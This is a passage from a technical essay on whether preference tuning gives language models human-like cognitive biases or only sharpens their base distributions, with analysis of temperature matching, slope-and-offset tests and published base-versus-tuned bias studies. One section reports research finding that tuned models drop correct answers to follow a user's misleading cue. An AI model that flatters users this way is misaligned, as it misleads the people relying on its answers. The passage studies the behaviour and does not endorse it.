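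Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in quality. One might be rambling or badly organized, and a base model might assign it a lower probability for the same reasons that raters find it less helpful. Part of α could therefore reflect the raters' good judgement instead of a preference for familiar text. The effect on the tuned model would be much the same, since a reward that rises with base probability sharpens the distribution whatever the raters' reasons.

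The data support the direction of the effect, but they are compatible with anything from slight to extreme sharpening. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while their formula requires the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average corresponds to only 0.0057 per unit of the total. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a temperature of 0.15, but 0.0057 gives 0.95, which is hardly any sharpening. If β were 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, an α of 0.0057 would also give a temperature of 0.15.

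A preference for familiar text is itself a human bias, so tuning can sharpen a model and transfer a rater bias at the same time. For example, raters might show no certainty effect but favour answers that sound familiar. Tuning on their ratings would sharpen the model, which can raise its certainty-effect score, just as lowering the temperature can. A temperature-matched base model would then reproduce the higher score. A researcher could conclude that the raters' own certainty effect was not needed to explain the score, but not that the raters' biases played no part.

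### The slope-and-offset test

The same mathematics provides a way to look for a changed preference and sharpening at once. Suppose raters reward typical text, as before, and also give a bonus of b to the biased answer. On a question with two permitted answers, the difference in reward between the biased answer and the alternative is a times the base log-odds, plus b. Dividing by β and adding the base log-odds gives

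tuned log-odds = (1 + a/β) × base log-odds + b/β

A researcher can plot the tuned model's log-odds against the base model's for many questions. If the assumptions hold, the points lie on a straight line. The line's slope measures sharpening, and its offset (the height at which it crosses the vertical axis) measures the change in preference. Sharpening alone gives a slope above 1 and an offset of zero, while a change in preference alone gives a slope of 1 and a nonzero offset.

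The table shows three cases with β = 0.1. Sharpening uses a = 0.05, which gives a slope of 1.5, and the bonus is b = 0.08, which gives an offset of 0.8.

| Base probability of the biased answer | Tuned, sharpening only | Tuned, bonus only | Tuned, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| 73% | 82% | 86% | 91% |

The three cases are hard to tell apart on questions where the base model leans towards the biased answer. They differ most on questions where it leans the other way, because sharpening lowers the biased answer's probability there and the bonus raises it. A test set therefore needs questions of both kinds. For example, if the base model's log-odds for the biased answer were 0.4 on every question and the tuned model's were 2.4, a slope of 6 with no offset would fit as well as a slope of 1 with an offset of 2.

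Matching entropy can make an offset look like sharpening. Suppose the base model gives the biased answer 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, and tuning adds 2 to the log-odds of each, raising the probabilities to 92% and 83%. The slope is 1, so tuning has not sharpened the distribution. But the tuned model is much less random, and the base model needs a temperature of about 0.2 to match its average entropy. At that temperature, the base model gives the biased answer 88% of the time on the first question and 12% on the second. The comparison still reveals the changed preference on the second question, but on the first, lowering the temperature nearly reproduces an increase that came from the offset. The fitted slope therefore estimates sharpening better than the matching temperature does.

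For a bias score, the researcher should fit separate offsets to the neutral and bias-inducing versions. Raters might like the $3,000 option whether or not it is certain, in which case both offsets would be positive and similar in size. Tuning would then have changed the model's preference without producing a certainty effect. Evidence that tuning strengthened the response to the trigger comes from the difference between the two offsets. The distinction also matters for belief bias. The target in the tests of Itzhak and colleagues is the correct verdict, and a reward for sound reasoning would make that verdict more likely in both versions.

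Researchers who can observe only each model's most probable answer can use a cruder check, which is to compare how many of the base model's choices tuning reverses in each direction. With a slope of 1.5 and an offset of 0.8, tuning switches the choice to the biased answer wherever that answer's probability started between 37% and 50%, and it reverses no other choices. Sharpening alone reverses none. Random changes during training should reverse about as many in each direction, provided the base model has similar numbers of near-ties just above and just below 50%.

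An offset can point towards the textbook answer instead of a human bias. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that in games played only once, tuned models predicted people's choices to be closer to the Nash equilibrium than base models did. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The result could be such an offset, or it could be sharpening if the base models already leaned towards the equilibrium. A plot of log-odds would help to distinguish the two.

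### Objections to the test

Noise in the base model's log-odds makes the fitted slope too shallow. If the true log-odds vary across questions with variance V, and measurement adds errors with variance E, ordinary regression multiplies the slope by V/(V + E). With a true slope of 2, V = 1 and E = 0.5, the fitted slope is 1.33. The shallower slope also creates a false offset. If the base model's average log-odds are 0.6 and the true offset is zero, the tuned model's average is 1.2, and the fitted line through that point has an offset of 0.4. A researcher would underestimate the sharpening and wrongly conclude that tuning had changed the model's preferences.

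Reading the logits directly removes sampling error but not error from wording, which may shift the base model's answer in different directions under different phrasings. The researcher can measure each question twice, with different phrasings, and correlate the two sets of log-odds. If the errors in the two sets are independent and of similar size, the correlation estimates V/(V + E), and dividing the fitted slope by this correlation corrects the flattening.

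A second, harder objection is that the base model learned from text written by people, so it may show a bias most strongly on the same questions as the raters do. Suppose the raters' bonus is k times the base model's log-odds instead of a constant b. The line then has a slope of 1 + (a + k)/β and no offset, which is the same pattern that sharpening produces. The raters' certainty effect has passed into the model, but neither this test nor a temperature-matched base model can detect it. The lack of an offset therefore does not rule out rater-bias transfer, although an offset is still evidence of a changed preference.

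Questions with no known bias can serve as a control. A general preference for typical text should produce the same slope on these questions as on those designed to provoke a bias. If the slope is 1.5 on the control questions and 3 on certainty-effect questions, general sharpening alone doesn't explain the results. Raters' biases might explain the difference, but typicality might also matter more for some subjects than for others.

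Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model, so the formula relates the tuned model to the SFT model. If SFT has its own slope and offset relative to the base model, preference tuning multiplies both by its slope and then adds its own offset. For example, if SFT has an offset of 0.5 and preference tuning is pure sharpening with a slope of 2, the final model has an offset of 1 relative to the base model, even without any bonus from raters.

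SFT does not have a predictable effect on randomness either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of the training data, depending on the model and the data. The slope for this stage could therefore be below 1. When developers have released the SFT model, the researcher should put it on the horizontal axis of the plot.

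The straight line describes the best solution to the training problem for the prompts in the training data. But real training stops before reaching that solution, and tests of cognitive bias mostly use questions that were not in the training data. Points that scatter widely around the line or follow a curve would suggest that the two numbers do not describe the change well.

### Sharpening whole answers

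Raters judge complete answers, denoted by y in the formula, so a reward for typical text sharpens the distribution over whole answers. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the distribution over each next token. The two operations are the same for single-token answers, but for longer ones they can favour opposite answers.

Suppose a base model begins with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A there are six equally likely endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 10%. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. At T = 0.5, per-token sampling squares 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales them, so the model starts with A 69% of the time, and the six endings remain equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives a total of 0.06 for the six that begin with A and 0.16 for the one that begins with B. After rescaling,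 answers that begin with A have a total probability of 27%.

The cause, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains, is that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas whole-answer sharpening rescales them once, over complete answers. With a power of γ, whole-answer sharpening gives a first token a share proportional to

p(token)^γ × Σ p(ending | token)^γ

The sum runs over all the ways to finish the answer. It equals 1 when the ending is certain and is small when the probability is spread over many endings. In the example, it is 1 for B and 1/6 for A. Per-token sampling leaves this factor out, so it ignores how uncertain the rest of the answer is. The two methods can agree on the favourite and still give different probabilities. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), whole-answer sharpening gives 21% to answers that begin with the more uncertain token, while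 a lower temperature gives them 31%.

The difference matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Imagine that A and B begin different lines of reasoning about the choice between the gamble and the sure $3,000. All six endings after A recommend the sure payment, and the ending after B recommends the gamble. The base model recommends the sure payment 60% of the time. Tuning that only rewarded typical text, with a power of 2, would reduce this to 27%, while lowering the base model's temperature to 0.5 would raise it to 69%. No temperature below 1 would bring it under 60%. A researcher who used the per-token comparison to test for sharpening would report that tuning had shifted the model's preference toward the gamble, although the training never rewarded either recommendation.

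Work on mathematics and programming makes it plausible that whole-answer sharpening explains much of what tuning does to reasoning, though this is still an open question. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a base model could match the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning by changing only how it was sampled. They sample from the power distribution, the base model's distribution over whole answers raised to a power and rescaled. Their method repeatedly regenerates part of an answer, then keeps or discards the new version so that the answers gradually come to follow the power distribution.

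This is slow because the model has to write many versions of each answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* approximates the power distribution by sampling at a low temperature and correcting each token's probability for the quality of what is likely to follow. The sum in the formula above makes the same correction. On mathematics, question answering and code, the method matched or surpassed a one-shot baseline that uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it ran more than ten times faster than repeated regeneration.

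These results show that a base model without further training can sometimes do as well as a trained one, as one would expect if the training mainly sharpened the base model's distribution. But equal accuracy is only weak evidence that the two models give the same answers. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also finds that existing samplers fail to reproduce the power distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation. A good score from one of them may therefore come partly from the sampler's approximations rather than from sharpening.

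Bias tests with short written answers require no special sampler. If only a few answers are permitted, the researcher can sum each answer's token log-probabilities, multiply the sums by the chosen power and convert the results back to probabilities. This tends to penalize longer answers, since every extra token lowers the sum, so the permitted answers should have similar lengths.

Long reasoning is more difficult because there are too many possible texts to list. In principle, a researcher could sample complete texts from the base model at T = 1 and, for a power of 2, weight each by its own probability. But two long texts can easily differ by 20 nats in log-probability, in which case one would count about 500 million times as much as the other, and a single sample would determine the result. *Sharpen Without Search* instead trains a model to imitate the power distribution, so that ordinary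 sampling approximates it. Such a model could serve as a control in bias research if researchers first checked it on short answers for which the exact distribution is known.

### Preference collapse and mode collapse

Tuned models sometimes give nearly all their probability to one answer. Several theories attribute this to the training objective, but not all of them describe sharpening. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines tuning when raters disagree. With β = 1 and two possible answers, the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea and the starting model recommends coffee 90% of the time, the tuned model recommends it 95% of the time. If the starting model recommends coffee 1% of the time,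 the tuned model recommends it only 2% of the time.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model's probability is close to 0 or 1 and the tuned model's stays there, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The imbalance comes from the starting model, and training fails to remove it. If the raters' preference is constant, the plot of log-odds is a line with a slope of 1 and an offset equal to the raters' own log-odds. The theory therefore predicts that tuning shifts the model's preferences without sharpening them, unless the raters' preferences happen to rise with the starting model's.

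A smaller β enlarges the offset, which can turn a mild bias among raters into a near-certain choice by the model. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about rater-bias transfer than about sharpening. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the sure $3,000 and the starting model is undecided. At β = 1, the tuned model chooses the sure payment 60% of the time, as the raters do. At β = 0.1, the offset is ten times as large and the model chooses the sure payment 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, a majority of 51% would be enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time.

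Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with each of two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, to see how common extreme starting probabilities are. The starting models usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in length, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. If so, the finding has little bearing on multiple-choice bias tests, in which every answer is one token long.

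GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about differences in reward. If the base model gives two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes one of them about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Lowering the temperature cannot do this, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. Near-total collapse onto one answer therefore doesn't, by itself, show that tuning sharpened the base model's distribution.

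*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts asked tuned models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option, and the gap between logits exceeded 14 nats on some tasks. If the base model's log-odds had been 0.4, sharpening would need a slope of 35 to reach 14, which means a temperature below 0.03. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.14 would be enough. The reward explanation requires a much less extreme assumption, but deciding between the two requires the base model's log-odds on the same prompts.

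Training can also cause a collapse that the formula for the best solution does not predict. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds between the two numbers. But across many values of β and repeated runs with ordinary KL penalties, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the goal of maximizing average reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

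Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. A researcher who saw only those runs could not distinguish them from sampling the base model at a temperature near zero, even though the reward did not favour typical text. Sharpening could not explain a run that settled on 2, but such a run would not be evidence of a rater bias either, because the reward treated the two numbers alike. Chance differences early in training can grow in the same way, so an offset found in a single tuned model is weaker evidence of rater-bias transfer than one that recurs when the training is repeated.

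## Bias tests that compare base and tuned models

The best-known evidence that tuning gives language models human-like biases comes from *Instructed to Bias*, the 2023 study whose certainty, decoy and belief tests the first section described. Itzhak and colleagues compared three base models with tuned models from the same families. DaVinci, the original GPT-3, has two tuned successors, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. OpenAI tuned both on instructions and also trained DaVinci-003 with RLHF. The other pairs are T5 with Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B with Mistral 7B-Instruct. Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B-Instruct had instruction tuning but no RLHF.

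The questions come from templates with varying prices, prizes and objects. The certainty test has 336 neutral and 504 bias-inducing questions, and the belief test has 672 of each. The decoy test has 432 neutral and 5,184 bias-inducing questions about frying pans, phones, cars and real estate. In the certainty and decoy tests, the options appear in every possible order.

| Bias score | DaVinci (base) | DaVinci-002 | DaVinci-003 | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 | Mistral (base) | Mistral-Instruct |
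|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

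On the certainty and belief tests, every base model scored within 0.1 of zero, while the tuned models scored between 0.17 and 0.67. Most of these increases were statistically significant, but T5's rise from 0.09 to 0.17 on the certainty test was not, and neither was the rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-002 on valid arguments.

The decoy results are less consistent. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it already chose the expensive target almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could not make that choice more common. It sometimes switched to the decoy, which cost even more.

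The belief scores may also partly reflect ability. A model that calls every argument valid gets a belief score of zero, because familiar objects make no difference to its answers. Among the GPT-3 models, belief scores rose with accuracy in judging the arguments. Some of the increase may therefore come from models that had started to reason about the arguments and reasoned better when the objects were familiar.

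### Two ways of scoring an answer

Itzhak and colleagues let the tuned models answer by greedy generation, which usually produced a short text such as "Option 1". The base models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers computed the likelihood of each answer on a fixed list and took the highest, after a correction called DC-PMI (domain-conditional pointwise mutual information). The correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare prompt, in this case the word "Answer:". It is meant to cancel any liking a model has for, say, "Option 2" whatever the question. With two answers,

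corrected log-odds = log-odds after the question − log-odds after "Answer:" alone

Both procedures record only the top answer. Lowering the temperature does not change the greedy choice or the sign of the corrected log-odds, because it divides both terms of the correction by the same number. If tuning had only sharpened single-token answers by the same factor on every prompt, it could not have produced the gap in the table. A temperature-matched base model, scored the same way, would have had the same scores as the original base model.

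The difference between the two procedures remains a possible explanation, because the same model can get different scores from them. Suppose a base model's log-odds for the sure $3,000 are −0.3 in the neutral version and 0.3 in the bias-inducing one, in either option position. Greedy scoring gives the maximum bias score of 1. Suppose also that after the bare word "Answer:" the model favours "Option 1" by 0.5. The correction then adds 0.5 to "Option 2" on every question. When the sure payment is Option 2, its corrected log-odds are 0.2 and 0.8, so the model chooses it in both versions. When it is Option 1, they are −0.8 and −0.2, so the model rejects it in both. The corrected bias score is therefore 0.

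The correction helps if the model also favors "Option 1" when given a full question. If it doesn't, the correction creates a preference for the other position. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the different scoring methods might influence the results. They tried DC-PMI on the tuned models in small-scale experiments and found similar scores. This is only partly reassuring, because a correction too small to change the choices of a model with strong preferences could still change those of a base model with weak ones. Scoring the base models without the correction would be a more informative check.

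Greedy generation and the likelihood method can also choose different answers when an answer has several tokens. If both answers begin with "Option" and differ only in the number, the single-token reasoning still applies. But a tokenizer might split "invalid" into "in" and "valid". Suppose a model gives "valid" a probability of 45% and "in" 50%, and then continues "in" with "valid" 80% of the time. Greedy generation produces "invalid", which has a total probability of 40%, while the likelihood method chooses "valid", which has 45%.

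The comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 avoids the scoring problem because both models answered by greedy generation. The certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, which uniform sharpening of single-token answers cannot explain. This is the study's best evidence that a later stage of training changed which answers a model favours. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, since OpenAI did not publish the details of either model's training. Greedy scoring also does not show how far the preferences moved, and nobody can now measure the models' log-odds on these questions because OpenAI has withdrawn all the DaVinci models.

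### DaVinci's preference for the last option

Itzhak and colleagues attribute DaVinci's negative decoy scores to the model choosing the last option almost every time, regardless of what it was. Because the options appear in every order, a model with this habit would pick the target as often as the random chooser in the first section and get a decoy score of −0.17. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. The same habit would give a certainty score of exactly zero, which is what DaVinci scored. The zero therefore doesn't show that DaVinci weighed the sure payment and the gamble consistently, because it may have chosen by position alone.

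The habit appeared even though the researchers had corrected for such preferences. Either the correction was too weak to remove it, or it caused the habit, as in the example above.

A strong position habit can also hide a bias that the model already has. Suppose the content of the question gives the sure payment log-odds of −0.25 in the neutral version and 0.25 in the bias-inducing version, but being listed last adds 2 to any option's log-odds. The model's top answer is always the last option, so its score is 0. If tuning removes only the position habit, the model chooses the gamble in the neutral version and the sure payment in the bias-inducing one. Its score rises to 1, even though the bias-inducing version raises the sure payment's log-odds by 0.5 both before and after tuning.

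This would be neither sharpening nor rater-bias transfer. Lowering the base model's temperature could not reproduce it, because that strengthens the position habit as much as everything else. A researcher who found that the temperature-matched base model still scored 0 might wrongly conclude that the raters' certainty effect had passed into the tuned model. Reading the probabilities at T = 1 would reveal part of the hidden bias, since the base model in this example scores about 5 points there. Averaging each question's log-odds over the two orders would cancel the position terms and reveal the full bias.

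### Examples that show only the format

Base models may also score low because they don't recognize the prompt as a question that calls for a choice. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by putting worked examples before each question. For the certainty and decoy tests, the examples were arbitrary choices, such as a white shirt or a black one, so they showed the format without revealing anything about gambles or decoys.

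With these examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. Base Mistral thus showed a certainty effect of about the same size without any tuning, so the original difference between 0.03 and 0.29 doesn't measure how much bias tuning added. A gap might still remain if both models saw the same number of examples, because Mistral-Instruct's certainty score also rose when it saw examples.

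Examples in the prompt also changed the scores of tuned models. DaVinci-003 scored 0.67 on the certainty test with no examples and 0.43 with one. GPT-4 often did not choose an option unless the prompt included an example, and it scored 0.20 with one. GPT-4 was newer but not less biased in every case, since it had a larger decoy effect than DaVinci-003 when the target was the expensive product (0.38 against 0.00).

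### Survey questions answered at temperature 1

Sharpening can affect the results of a study that samples its answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and discarded any that were not one of the permitted letters. They changed opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans in five ways known to sway people. They also made three kinds of change that don't stop people from understanding a question, such as typing errors and scrambled letters. In all, they had 2,578 pairs of questions.

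In the acquiescence test, a leading phrase such as "Wouldn't you agree" invites agreement. The allow/forbid test is based on the finding that people are more willing to say something should not be allowed than to say it should be forbidden. Another test reverses the order of the options. The last two change the scale, one by adding "don't know" and the other by adding or removing a middle option. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Positive numbers are shifts in the direction seen in people.

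| Change to the question | Base 7B, 13B, 70B | Chat 7B, 13B, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Leading phrase (acquiescence) | 2, −12, 7 | 1, 2, 11 |
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | −60, −55, −42 | −7, −7, 4 |
| Options in reverse order | 25, 46, 5 | −10, −9, 0 |
| "Don't know" added | 4, 4, 2 | −1, 0, 2 |
| Middle option added or removed | 1, −3, 12 | 20, 21, 26 |

Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that the chat models, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, were less sensitive to bias-inducing wording than the base models, apart from the middle-option test. But the chat models were more sensitive to the changes that people ignore. Their shifts were larger in 23 of 29 settings, and 81% larger on average. (The settings are not all independent, because the two tests that alter the scale share the same original questions and so repeat the same typing-error results.)

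Sharpening could in principle make a model both less sensitive and more sensitive, because a lower temperature can shrink some shifts and enlarge others. The published averages allow a more specific test.

Lowering the temperature can easily reproduce the larger effects of typing errors. If an error moves a base model from 50% to 55%, the same error moves it from 50% to 69% at a temperature of 0.25. The middle-option result could also come from sharpening. If a base model gives the five options on a scale 18%, 20%, 24%, 20% and 18%, removing the middle option raises the combined share of the two moderate answers from 40% to 53%, a shift of 13 points. At a temperature of 0.2, the shift is 28 points, because the model favors the middle option more strongly when it is available and the moderate answers more strongly when it is not. The 70B models' shifts were 12 and 26 points.

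The allow/forbid result is much harder to reproduce. Its score is the share of "No" answers to whether something is acceptable, minus the share of "Yes" answers to whether it should be forbidden. "Yes" is option A in both versions, so if a model chooses A with an average probability of a across the two versions, its score is 1 − 2a. The 7B base model's score of −60 points means it chose A about 80% of the time. A model that always answered A regardless of the wording would score −100. The large negative scores may therefore mean that the wording had too little effect on the base models' answers, not that it biased them. In all three base models, the shift also tended to be larger on questions where the model was more certain of its original answer (correlations between uncertainty and shift size were −0.71 to −0.79), as we would expect if the models tended to answer A.

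If the 7B base model gave A about 80% of the time on every question, a temperature of 0.5 would raise that to 94% and move the score from −60 to −88, further from the chat model's −7. Lowering the temperature can move the score towards zero only if the share of A varies greatly between questions. In the most favourable case, the model always gives A on 60% of the questions and gives B very slightly more than half the time on the rest. As the temperature approaches zero, the average share of A then falls to 60% and the score rises to −21, the highest it can reach at any temperature below 1.

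Even under an extreme assumption, then, sharpening would not produce the 7B chat model's score of −7. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the test has only 40 questions and the score has a standard error of about 8 points. The corresponding limits are −10 for the 13B model and +16 for the 70B model. Sharpening could therefore produce the 70B chat model's score of 4, but only if the answers fell into two similarly extreme groups. A simpler explanation is that tuning weakened the tendency to answer A. The reverse-order results are less informative, because an average over questions with several options can change sign with temperature.

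RLHF may not be necessary for this change. Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, scored 7 on the allow/forbid test and −10 with the options in reverse order. Both scores are closer to the chat model's than to the base model's. Tjuatja and colleagues released their sampled answers, so other researchers could estimate each question's log-odds and check how the answers are distributed. But with 50 samples, an option with a probability of 1% has a 61% chance of never appearing, so the estimates would be poor for questions that a model nearly always answers the same way.

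### Comparisons that score both models alike

Later work makes it harder to say that tuning generally adds bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak and colleagues repeated the comparison with OLMo, an open model. After tuning, OLMo's certainty score and its belief score on valid arguments fell significantly, while its belief score on invalid arguments rose. All three scores rose for T5.

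In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in scoring by giving the base and tuned versions of five models the same prompts and recording the most probable answer letter for each. Their tests measure whether a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, changes a correct answer to the wrong one the cue suggests. The paired design is the same, although these are not the classic biases of judgement.

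| Model | Answers changed by the cue, base | Answers changed by the cue, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the cues almost never changed the base model's answer. Each answer was the model's top choice among single letters, so uniform sharpening would not have changed the counts. However, only questions that a model gets right without the cue can add to its count, and a base model may get fewer right. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also give the rate among questions the model got right without the cue, which was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after SFT. SFT caused the largest change of any stage, and it came before the developers used any preference data, so raters' preferences between answers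 cannot explain that increase, at least in this model.

They also looked for traces of the cues in the models' internal activations. If tuning merely amplified an existing response, the base model's activations should already predict on which questions the tuned model would follow the cue. The activations predicted this only slightly better when the cue was present than when it was absent. The trace was clearest for explicitly suggested answers.

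A base model may have been indirectly exposed to tuning. Qwen's developers, for example, used tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be why base Qwen follows the cues, but they cannot test this with their comparison.

Tuning made almost no difference in a newer Qwen model, far less than changing the prompt did. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judged 327 research proposals that experts had already assessed. Both were far too optimistic. The base model recognized 19.0% of the unsound proposals and the tuned model 19.2%. A more aggressive prompt raised these figures to 98.7% and 89.3%, but both models then rejected most of the sound proposals as well.

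### Current bias tests and the missing control

Most recent bias studies no longer compare tuned models with their base models. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tests eight instruction-tuned models at temperature 0. The models were chosen partly to compare the companies' training methods, but they also differ in pretraining, and the paper includes no base models that could separate the two effects.

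Kraishan's October 2026 study, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tests whether more reasoning reduces bias. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven tuned models from four families, using 30 scenarios that cover six biases. The reasoning models were asked to stay within limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens, and Kraishan recorded how many they used. Only the Claude model's reasoning grew with the limit, from none to an average of 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit.

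The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that did not reason. Their shifts were on average 0.03 larger on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, within the range that each model produced.

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, was reliably reversed, with an average of −0.34. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because one has already invested in it) also had negative averages in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias were too few to establish the reversals.

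If raters' own framing bias had passed into these models and nothing had counteracted it, the framing score would be positive. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed the models past neutrality, but offers this only as an interpretation. The study included no base models, so it cannot establish whether tuning caused the reversal, enlarged it or left it unchanged. It also sampled every model at temperature 1, which does not make their outputs equally random.

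Knipper and colleagues ran 20 of their models at several temperatures, but this does not fill this gap. A tuned model that already gives one answer 99.9% of the time will behave almost identically at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, so we can learn little from it about how temperature would affect a base model whose answers are more spread out.

No published study appears to have run a temperature-matched or entropy-matched base model on cognitive-bias tests. This control matters for studies that sample their answers, including the Llama 2 survey experiment, but would add nothing to studies that record the top single-token answer, such as that of Gupta and colleagues. The entropy-matched comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* shows that the method is practical, but it used mathematics problems.

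The closest available data come from a simpler task. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of every answer. The main comparison is at temperature 1, where the tuned models avoid round numbers and the base models do not. Ansari also computed and released the distributions at six other temperatures, from 0.1 to 2. A researcher could interpolate between these distributions to estimate the temperature at which each base model's entropy equals its tuned counterpart's, then check whether the base model avoids round numbers at that temperature too.

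## Prompt format and instruction following as sources of the difference

Because a base model continues text, it may follow a bare question with another question, as on a quiz page, or with a paragraph of commentary, as in a textbook. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models commonly respond to a bare request by repeating it, adding questions of their own, supplying more context, or answering in a way people find unhelpful.

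The base model's next-token distribution combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the kind of text that comes next. Only uncertainty about the answer is relevant to a bias score. But if a researcher matches temperatures on the entropy of the whole distribution, uncertainty about the kind of text also affects the match, and often dominates it.

### Three parts of the entropy

Let m be the answer mass, the total probability that a model gives to the permitted answers. The entropy of the next token splits exactly into

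H = h(m) + m × H_answers + (1 − m) × H_other

The first term, h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), is the uncertainty about whether the model gives a permitted answer. H_answers is the entropy of the permitted answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and H_other is the entropy of all other tokens, rescaled in the same way.

A base model might give A a probability of 0.30, B 0.20, and each of 50 other tokens 0.01, while the tuned model gives A 0.70 and B 0.30.

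| Contribution to entropy (nats) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a permitted answer appears | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which answer | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Which other text | 1.96 | 0 |
| Total | 2.99 | 0.61 |

When the probabilities of A and B are rescaled to sum to 1, the base model's 60 to 40 split has an entropy of 0.67 nats, only slightly more than the 0.61 nats of the tuned model's 70 to 30 split. Nearly all of the gap in total entropy comes from the probability on text other than A and B.

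Lowering the base model's total entropy to 0.61 nats requires a temperature of about 0.38. At that temperature the 50 other tokens have almost no probability, but A's share of the two answers rises from 60% to about 75%, above the tuned model's 70%. Compared with this control, tuning appears to have lowered A's share by about five points, although it actually raised it by ten.

The error carries over to bias scores. Suppose the figures above are for the bias-inducing version of a question, and in the neutral version both models split the same answer mass evenly between A and B. The base model's bias score is then 10 points and the tuned model's is 20. Matching total entropy, averaged over the two versions, requires a temperature of about 0.36 and raises the base model's score to 26, so tuning seems to have produced less bias than sharpening alone would. Matching the entropy of the rescaled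 answers requires a temperature of 0.48 and gives a score of 20. The second result is correct here, because multiplying the base model's log-odds by 2.1 accounts for the tuned model's answers to both versions.

Temperature also changes the answer mass. In the example, a temperature of 0.38 raises it from 50% to more than 99%, since no other single token is as probable as A or B. If the other half of the probability were all on one token, such as a line break, the same temperature would cut the answer mass to 26%, and greedy decoding would never return an answer.

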